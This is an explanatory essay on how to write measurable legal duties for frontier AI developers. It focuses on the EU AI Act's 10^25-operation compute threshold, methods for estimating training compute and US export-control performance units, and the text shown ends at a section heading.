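# Measurable duties for frontier AI developers and the units they depend on

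## What makes a duty measurable

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Legal duties on such companies are recent. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues note in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Several American states and China have their own rules, and some developers have set conditions for themselves in published safety policies.

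How easily a duty can be checked depends on how precisely the drafter wrote it and how well anyone can measure the thing it concerns. Most duties fall somewhere between a duty to file a report by 1 June, which is easy to check, and a duty to make a model "safe", which is close to impossible to check because there is no agreed way to measure safety.

### From a vague duty to a testable one

Few people would object to the rule "Developers must test their models adequately before release," but it could not be enforced because "developer," "adequately" and "release" are undefined. A company that adapted someone else's model could deny that it is the developer. A company that ran one afternoon of tests could call them adequate. "Release" could mean the public launch, the day a business customer first got access, or the day the company's own engineers began to work with the model.

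Suppose a regulator wrote this instead (the test and most of the numbers are invented):

> A company that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model must run version 3 of test T on it at least 30 days before anyone outside the company gets access. Test T has 200 tasks, and its protocol fixes the tools and the number of attempts. Reference model R completed 40% of the tasks. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the new model's completion rate is above 50%, the company must notify the regulator and hold the release until the regulator replies. The company keeps a transcript of every run. The regulator appoints an auditor, who repeats 50 randomly drawn tasks.

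This is clumsy, but an outsider could check it. The only real number is 10^25 operations, which is a threshold in the EU AI Act.

| Part of the duty | Vague version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | "developers" | companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations |
| Quantity | none | share of tasks completed |
| Unit | none | percentage points on version 3 of test T |
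| Baseline | none | reference model R's 40% |
| Permitted error | none | the upper end of the 95% interval counts |
| Deadline and the event that fixes it | "before release" | 30 days before first outside access |
| Evidence | none | a transcript of every run |
| Checker | none | an auditor whom the regulator appoints |

Even stating whom a duty binds requires care. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national AI rules, codes each provision by who bears it (provider, deployer, supplier, public authority and so on) and separately by its force, which ranges from "must" through several grades of "should", including advice that nobody in particular is responsible for following. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask organisations that build or use frontier AI to publish who can stop a system. They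 accept an answer only if it contains an identifiable person rather than just a company, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They also accept an honest statement that nobody has yet tested the stop.

A regulator can set a unit by agreement. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that many scales and units rest on consensus rather than ground truth. The agreement has to specify the version of any benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) it uses. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, warns that a new version can change the scale. For example, a 40% baseline from version 2 would be of little use for interpreting a score on version 3.

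Drafters most often forget to specify the permitted error, which can decide the case. A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. Suppose the new model completes 88 of the 200 tasks, or 44%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 51%. The upper end is above 50%, so the company must notify. If the regulator had written "lower end" instead, the company would have been free to release. By this approximation, every score from 87 to 113 tasks would require notification under the "upper end" wording but not under the "lower end" wording. With 2,000 tasks, the two wordings would give different results only for scores between about 48% and 52%.

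A duty can miss large gains if its baseline changes with each release. Suppose a duty applies only when a new model is measurably better than the company's previous one. If ten releases in a row each improved by three points, too little for the test to detect, the tenth would score thirty points above the starting model without any of them triggering the duty. This problem can arise with any approximate comparison, because if A is roughly equal to B and B is roughly equal to C, A may still differ noticeably from C. Using a fixed reference model avoids the problem, but that model becomes outdated.

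The last two rows of the table depend on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, and verification of its safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". A checker who sees only the published report can confirm that the company published it, but not that its claims are true.

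### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call the rewritten duty a rule and the original a standard. A legislature sets a rule's content before anyone acts, while officials and courts supply much of a standard's content afterwards, when they apply it to what someone did. Schuett and colleagues, who call standards "principles", give the example of a motorway, where a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle.

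Montana's basic speed rule once had no numerical limit. The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (1997) allowed any speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper" and listed factors to consider, such as traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight and the state of the road. In March 1996 a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new Camaro at 85 miles per hour on a dry road, in daylight, with hardly any traffic. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) records that the officer thought 85 unreasonable but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's Attorney General could not name a lawful speed either, and about 190 officers were on the road, each using individual judgment. The court struck down the speed clause as too vague and observed that the statute gave no weights for the factors. Montana then returned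 to a numerical limit, 75 miles per hour on interstate highways, as the Deseret News reported in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

The doctrine behind that judgment concerns penal statutes, so it would not automatically defeat a civil duty on an AI company. The practical difficulty still applies, because two honest officials can consider the same list of unweighted factors and disagree. The court also noted that determining a safe speed requires calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign. Setting a numerical limit on AI models requires people who can do the equivalent calculation.

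The choice between rules and standards depends partly on cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of legal drafting, finds that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. Because a law is drafted once but interpreted each time it is applied, this favours rules where many people often do the same thing, as motorists do. Frontier developers are few and each release is different, which is a fair argument for standards in this field. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be crude (one speed limit for every road) or elaborate (a limit for each bend).

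Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation of frontier AI start with standards, in the form of high-level principles under close oversight, and add more rules as knowledge grows. They argue that specific rules would go out of date quickly, catch harmless cases, miss harmful ones and encourage companies to tick boxes or game the wording. Their example of gaming is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that recognised the emissions test. The recommendation depends on stated assumptions, including that developers know best how to improve safety practices and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They say that anyone who doubts those assumptions may prefer more rules. One of their sample rules falls in the wide middle of the spectrum between rules and standards. It requires a developer to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities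 before releasing it, but leaves open nearly everything in the table above.

### Inputs, processes and outcomes

Duties also differ in what the checker looks at: what went into a model, what the developer did, or what came out.

Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, is the usual input. Its advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". A developer cannot count its users until after launch, which is too late for a duty to handle the training data in a certain way. The EU's Act also lets the regulator consider other measures, including the number of parameters, benchmark results and a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. The weakness of compute is that it is only a proxy for capability, meaning what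 a model can do when someone prompts and equips it properly and gives it enough attempts. There is little public data for testing how closely the two are linked. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found only seven systems that appeared in both its resource and capability tables. The California report accordingly advises policymakers to keep a way of changing the metric as well as the threshold.

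A process duty tells the developer to do something, such as run a test, publish a report or bring in an outside auditor. The American handbook on laboratory biosafety takes this approach, even specifying where handwashing sinks should go. An inspector can verify a sink or a report without determining how dangerous the work is. But a developer can comply by running a poor test on time and documenting it well.

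Outcome duties limit the risk of harm directly, for example by prohibiting any model above a given level of risk. They let the developer choose the means, which suits a field where the best means keep changing. Crash test rules for cars are similar, since the manufacturer has to meet a safety objective but may choose the design. A manufacturer can crash a car and examine the dummy, but nobody can stage a catastrophe to find out how likely a model made it. Outcome duties on AI therefore tend to rely on a test of capability, and their effectiveness then depends on that test.

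The invented duty above combines all of these. The amount of compute determines which developers it applies to, the testing is a process, and the 50% mark is an attempt to measure an outcome.

### Operations, training and inference

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers by a computer. Engineers measure the total work of training a model in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The two units differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, and a law that confuses them cannot work. Total work equals the hardware's rated speed multiplied by the running time and by the share of that speed the hardware achieves. Ten thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% of that rate for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

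Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In the first phase, pre-training, a program shows the model huge amounts of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. Post-training comes next. In one form of it, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing the attempts, and the drafter of a compute threshold has to decide whether to count it.

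Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, also uses compute. A user can choose to use more by letting the model work longer or try several times, which often raises its score. A better harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and limits, often raises the score too. The same parameters can therefore produce different scores on the same test, so the invented duty fixes the tools and the number of attempts.

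### What each kind of scale allows a law to say

FLOP have a convenient property that many measures of AI lack. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the usual classification of measurement scales, which the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens published in 1946. The classification sorts scales by how much of the arithmetic on their numbers corresponds to something in the world. Perrier (2025) applies it to AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, and most of the AI examples here are his.

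| Scale | Everyday example | AI example | Wording it permits | Wording it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (names only) | bus route numbers | type of model architecture | "is of type A" | "more than" |
| Ordinal (order) | Mohs scale of mineral hardness, 1 to 10 | rank on a leaderboard | "higher than", "at least level 3" | "two levels' worth of improvement" |
| Interval (equal steps) | degrees Celsius | a statistically estimated ability score | "five points above the baseline" | "twice as much", "20% more" |
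| Ratio (equal steps and a true zero) | metres, kilograms, seconds | training time, energy, FLOP | "twice as much", "a tenth of" | |

An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6, and on the Kelvin scale, which starts at a true zero, the ratio is about 1.1. A 20% cap on the yearly growth of capability would also depend on an arbitrary zero if the regulator measured capability with an index, a single score derived from many benchmarks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, instead expresses capability as a time horizon in hours of human work, which have a true zero.

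The percentage of tasks completed has a true zero, so a model that scores 80% has completed twice as many tasks as one that scores 40%. It is not necessarily twice as capable, because the extra tasks may be much harder or much easier than the others. A model that scores 0% may still have some capability, since the test may have been too hard to detect it.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should aim for ratio scales, on which zero means that a task does not require an ability at all. But its own rubrics sort tasks into whole-number levels from 0 to 5, which form an ordinal scale. The paper appeals to the convention that researchers may treat an ordinal scale with five or more levels as an interval or ratio scale. That convention may be adequate for research, but a company facing a fine would have good reason to contest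 it.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it on an unchanged object gives consistent results. It is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A tape measure gives reliable measurements of a person's height, but height is not a valid measure of driving skill.

AI models are hard to measure reliably because they often choose their words partly at random and because, as Perrier notes, a system can change internally in ways that an outsider does not see. Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* defines reliability as the share of variance in scores that comes from differences in the models' ability. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, from particular models suiting particular tasks, and from leftover noise. The number of tasks also matters. The auditor in the invented duty repeats 50 tasks, which gives a total score with an error of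 about 14 percentage points either way. That would expose gross misreporting and little else, so the auditor would do better to compare the repeated tasks with the company's transcripts one by one.

Adding more tasks does not correct a consistent error. Truong and Koyejo describe an AI judge that favours an answer because of its position on the page. Its verdicts can be perfectly repeatable, so a reliability analysis can miss the fault.

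Validity is harder to establish, because different underlying explanations can produce identical scores. Truong and Koyejo conclude that evaluators can't observe validity directly in the data and have to build a case for it from several kinds of evidence, such as whether the tasks cover the ability in question and whether the results hold in other settings. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, propose turning a loose concept into a systematic definition, then into a procedure, and then applying the procedure to cases. They ask for the same treatment of the context and the metric. For test T, this would mean defining the danger, such as help with cyberattacks, before writing any tasks, and then showing that success on the tasks corresponds to real help for an attacker. The rewritten duty required none of this,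 so two auditors could agree exactly on a model's passing score on test T and learn nothing about whether the model was safe to release.

### Questions for every duty

1. Whom does the duty bind, and can a company tell in time that it is covered?
2. What quantity decides the matter, in what unit and on what kind of scale?
3. What is the baseline, and does it stay fixed?
4. How large is the measurement error, and which side bears it?
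5. What event starts the clock, and who knows when it happened?
6. What evidence must the developer keep, and who may see it?
7. Who checks, who pays the checker, and what can the checker do about a breach?
8. Would two competent people, working separately from the same evidence, reach the same verdict?
9. If a developer complied to the letter, would the danger behind the duty be any smaller?

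## The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act mainly uses the amount of computation spent on training to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must then meet the Act's duties on evaluation, risk, incident reporting and security against attack. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations.

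### Notice, rebuttal and designation

Article 51 of the Act contains the presumption, and Article 52 sets out the procedure. Under the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

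The second alternative usually applies first, because a company reserves chips for a large training run long before the run ends. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks providers to estimate the total number of operations before the main pre-training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the total, because the Commission counts later training by the same provider as part of the same model, so a model could pass the threshold after its release. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

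The two weeks begin when a company forecasts that it will cross the threshold, and outsiders can't see that forecast. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose starting the period when a developer commits resources to pre-training. That would help, since this commitment usually leaves dated records. Erben and colleagues add that someone still has to define how certain a provider must be of crossing the threshold before the two weeks begin.

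A provider can contest the presumption by sending arguments with its notice. On the Commission's reading, a provider succeeds mainly by showing, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. Safeguards do not rebut the presumption, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

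The European Commission also says that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, although the Act's threshold is a fixed number. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could have been near the frontier in 2023. A provider that trained one today could reasonably argue that it is far from the frontier, and the Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

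The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the Act's other criteria, such as benchmark results and reach. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

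### What counts as training compute

The European Commission applies a broad rule to the 10^25 threshold, counting all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then lists examples of what is included and what is excluded.

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
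| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including the samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Earlier training of any weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers |
| | Research from which only people learn, including failed experiments |
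| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If the reported figure is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could therefore be on either side of the threshold. The guidelines apply the threshold to the estimate itself, with no allowance for error in either direction. This rule is simple, but it gives a provider near the threshold a reason to prefer whichever defensible method produces the lower number.

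### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. During training, a program passes each token (a word or fragment of a word) through the network and then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The way back requires two calculations of similar size, one for the error signal that goes to the previous layer and one for the adjustment to the parameter itself, which makes 4 more. Training therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter per token:

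C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting repeats.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the share of that peak the chips achieved. Engineers report N × L in chip-hours, which must be converted to chip-seconds.

The first formula leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that compares each token with the others in its context. In a standard design, attention increases the formula's total by a fraction roughly equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network). The formula is therefore a safe shortcut only when the width is well above one twelfth of the context length. In a footnote, the European Commission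 seems to have misstated this condition by using the number of parameters instead of the width. Any model with a billion parameters easily passes that test, even if attention makes up a substantial share of its computation.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published unusually full figures for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion pre-training tokens. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, whose peak speed is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s at the precision Meta mainly used. The paper reports that the chips achieved 38% to 43% of that peak, depending on the configuration, and 41% in one of the main configurations.

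By the first method, 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25. For the second, 30.84 million hours are 1.11 × 10^11 seconds, and chips running at full speed for that long would perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The result depends on the utilisation:

| Method | Result | Relative to the first method |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | |
| Chip-hours at 38% | 4.2 × 10^25 | 10% higher |
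| Chip-hours at 41% | 4.5 × 10^25 | 19% higher |
| Chip-hours at 43% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 25% higher |
| Chip-hours at 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 45% higher |

The last row uses 50% because the Commission assumes that utilisation in its worked examples when it does not know a model's actual figure. For Llama, that assumption would make the two methods' results differ by more than the 30% margin.

Two corrections remove much of the gap at 41%. Chips stand idle when a run crashes and restarts, and Meta reported effective training time of just over 90%, which lowers 4.5 to about 4.1. Attention adds around 4% to the first method's estimate at the context length Meta used for most of the training, which raises 3.8 to about 3.9. The close agreement is partly luck, since the chip-hours may well include work other than pre-training.

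None of this could change the legal result for Llama, because every figure is about four times the threshold or more. But if Meta had trained the same model on 3.7 trillion tokens, the first method would give 9.0 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and the second, with the same 19% gap, would give 1.07 × 10^25, which is above it. Both estimates would be within the permitted error and the provider may use either, so two competent people could work from the same records and disagree on whether the duties apply.

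Larger mistakes are easy to make with the hardware formula. Nvidia advertises a speed for the H100 about twice as high, which chips reach only when a particular pattern of zeros lets them skip half the work. The term "utilisation" can also mislead, because monitoring software often uses it for the share of time a chip is doing anything at all. That share can be close to 100% while the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, so using it in the formula would more than double the answer.

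### Mixtures of experts, distillation and reinforcement learning

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The Commission's annex does not mention this design. Its formula uses P for the total number of parameters and applies only to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, a provider has to follow the more general rule of counting the operations actually performed, which in practice means replacing P with the number of parameters active for each token.

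Counting all of a model's parameters instead of only the active ones can put it over the threshold. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the active parameters, a third of the threshold, and 6.0 × 10^25 with all of them, six times the threshold. The lower figure is correct, but a statute that used the formula without specifying active parameters would bring the model into scope.

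Distillation means training a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the parent. The provider must count the operations used to generate the training data toward the student's total, unless that data is public, but may leave out the operations used to train the parent. For example, training a hypothetical student with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations. If a parent with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, that adds 0.8 × 10^24, because generation uses only the forward pass, at 2 operations per parameter per token. The student's total is then 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, even if training the parent took five times the threshold.

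If the developer kept only a tenth of what the parent wrote, though, it still has to count all ten trillion tokens. That adds 8 × 10^24 operations instead, and the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25. The same student, trained on the same data, now exceeds the threshold because of the discarded text. The European Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones. Read literally, though, the Commission's exemption for public data would let the developer bring the total back down to 4.2 × 10^24 by publishing the synthetic data.

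When a developer starts a new model from an existing model's weights, the compute used to train the existing model counts in full toward the new model's total. Training on the existing model's outputs can pass on much the same ability, but it does not add that compute to the total.

The annex does not name reinforcement learning either, although developers now use a lot of compute for it. The rule on synthetic data probably covers the attempts that a model generates during this training. If the model makes eight attempts at each task and the developer trains on one, each token used takes 16 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to learn from. A provider that counted only the learning would report 27% of the true total, far outside the 30% margin. The exemption for auxiliary models covers the compute used to train a reward model, but the guidelines don't address the compute used to run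 one over millions of attempts. That compute probably counts under the general rule.

Erben and colleagues favour a similar approach, counting everything that directly updates a deployed model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. They acknowledge that their evidence was limited. Among companies making reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), they found that only DeepSeek had published much about its training methods and compute, and they based some of their guidance on informal conversations with companies' employees.

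### The 10^23 line and the one-third rule

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which nobody can measure directly. The European Commission therefore uses an indicative test of whether training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts toward this threshold. A model that passes the test but has a narrow use, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose, but an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be.

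The Commission chose 10^23 operations as the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Its examples show that size and compute are only loosely related. A model with 600 million parameters exceeds 10^23, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it, at 7.5 × 10^22.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company could modify it using more compute than the systemic-risk threshold without taking on a provider's duties. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations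 for a model with systemic risk. A company modifying a very large model therefore faces a much lower limit if it can't find out the original figure.

The rule also handles successive modifications poorly. If four companies in turn each add a quarter of the original compute, the final model has had twice the original training compute, yet none of the four seems to have met the one-third criterion. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". The assumption behind the rule, that changing a model's risk takes a lot of compute, is reasonable for new abilities but much less so for removing safeguards, since a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

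### Compute as a proxy for danger

Compute can be measured fairly reliably. The dispute is about its validity, that is, whether a large training run indicates a dangerous model.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for a compute threshold. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or they behave in ways their developers did not intend. A developer can estimate compute before training, while there is still time to prepare, and cannot easily reduce it without making the model worse. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing the model. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler propose compute as a first filter and do not claim that it measures risk well.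 The filter would pick out models for closer examination, and evaluations should then determine what safeguards each model needs.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the thresholds now in law are short-sighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. The scaling laws that link compute to performance predict how well a model guesses the next token in its training text, not whether it can help someone make a weapon. Smaller models also keep overtaking larger ones. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth of the compute.

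Her example is strong evidence against comparing models from different years by their compute, but weaker evidence against using compute to pick out the newest and largest models, since a developer that knows how to make a good small model can use the same methods to make a better large one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficiency gains let more people reach a given level of ability but also raise the level that the biggest spenders can reach, so new abilities still tend to appear first in the largest models. Compute therefore remains useful for examining new dangers when they first appear, though it becomes less useful every year for regulating every model with a given dangerous ability.

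The California report on frontier AI policy is closer to Heim and Koessler's position than its reputation as a critique suggests. It finds compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but says that for most purposes policymakers should combine it with other measures, such as a model's risk evaluations and its effects after release. The EU combines measures in this way by allowing models below its compute threshold to be designated too. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, suggests using benchmark scores.

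Under the AI Act, a provider whose model crosses the threshold takes on the full set of duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. A pure filter would require only a notice and perhaps a test, so the reply that a threshold is only a filter does not fully fit the EU's law. A false alarm therefore burdens a provider more than Heim and Koessler assume, though the safeguards the provider must adopt still depend on the risks it finds.

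Inference is a harder problem for the proxy, because letting a finished model work for longer can improve its results without changing the training total. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened partly for this reason. The training total still reflects some of this gain, because reasoning models learn to use extra time through reinforcement learning, which counts as training. Users also pay for inference each time, which limits how many people can run a model at its most capable, although a well-funded attacker needs to do so only a few times.

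The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable approach at present. That seems about right, given the available choices. The Commission's claim is weaker than saying that the 10^25 threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones, which nobody has shown.

### How a fixed number ages

As developers find more efficient methods, they need less compute for the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued, the compute needed would halve 4.5 times in three years, so performance that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. Across the 95% interval, the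 three-year reduction ranges from about 6-fold to about 150-fold. Even a 6-fold reduction would bring a model that was just over the threshold in 2023 well below it.

Meanwhile, developers are using more compute to train models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and expected more to be added each year than the year before. A rule for "the most advanced models" would apply to more than a hundred, most of them ordinary by then. The fixed threshold therefore misses efficient models that are as capable as the frontier models of 2023, and covers large models that are no longer exceptional.

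Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more models that should be covered. Which error matters more depends on the threshold's purpose, and the Act is ambiguous about this. It defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models, which favours raising the threshold. But a model that can help an attacker can still do so after a competitor releases a stronger one, which is a reason not to raise it.

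Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the top 10 to 20 models, rather than treating it as a fixed level of ability, and reviewing it regularly. Hooker similarly suggests a threshold based on a percentile of recent models. A threshold could also cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a far steadier workload for a regulator than under a fixed threshold.

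A relative threshold is harder to comply with, however. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. A developer planning a run today would have to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they mostly keep secret, and a single enormous run could release every other company from its duties. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by publishing a threshold once a year and applying it to runs that start the following year. The Commission is well placed to do this, since providers already have to send it their compute estimates. It would still need its power to designate models below the threshold, to deal with dangers that don't fade as the frontier advances.

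### The number in force and the missing list

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to update them, but it judges when an update is necessary.

The threshold was still 10^25 operations in April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus on AI then amended the Act in July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the amendment's purpose as dealing with problems such as missing technical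 standards and delays in setting up national authorities. There is no sign that the Commission has changed the threshold since.

It is harder to find out which models are officially over the threshold. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published this list or announced any designation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but these do not reveal which models either company has notified. The newsletter also reports an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute. For now, outsiders have to estimate a model's compute to judge whether it is covered, and few developers publish figures like those Meta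 gave for Llama.

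## Export controls: units of chip performance in law

The EU's threshold is based on the total computation used in a training run. Export-control law has regulated hardware by speed for much longer, and the United States has defined three successive units for it: composite theoretical performance, adjusted peak performance and total processing performance. Each can be calculated from a data sheet without running the hardware. They differ mainly in how they weight low-precision arithmetic.

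These rules apply to companies that sell or ship hardware and, since November 2026, to some data centres that rent it out. Developing a model does not by itself bring a company under them, so a company that trains a model in Texas on chips it bought there does not have to comply.

### Composite theoretical performance

In the 1990s American officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The formula took a processor's rate of calculation, R, and adjusted it for the length of the numbers, WL, in bits:

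TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted as one operation, an operation on 32-bit numbers as two thirds of one, and an operation on 16-bit numbers as half of one. For a machine with several processors, the exporter added up their scores but discounted every score after the first by a factor that depended on how the processors shared memory or how fast their connections were.

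The limits set in this unit rose quickly. National-security controls started at 260 MTOPS until 1998 and at 2,000 afterwards, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses such exports. Higher limits determined which computers a seller could ship without an individual licence. In October 2000 the Bureau's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, set this limit at 28,000 MTOPS for a group of countries that included China and Russia. Its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives "continuing technological advancement" as the reason. The government raised the limit to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 in 2002, nearly seven times the October 2000 limit.

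Ordinary computers repeatedly reached performance limits meant for supercomputers. According to the 2006 rule, owners of personal computers used to ask the government how the export controls applied to them.

### Adjusted peak performance

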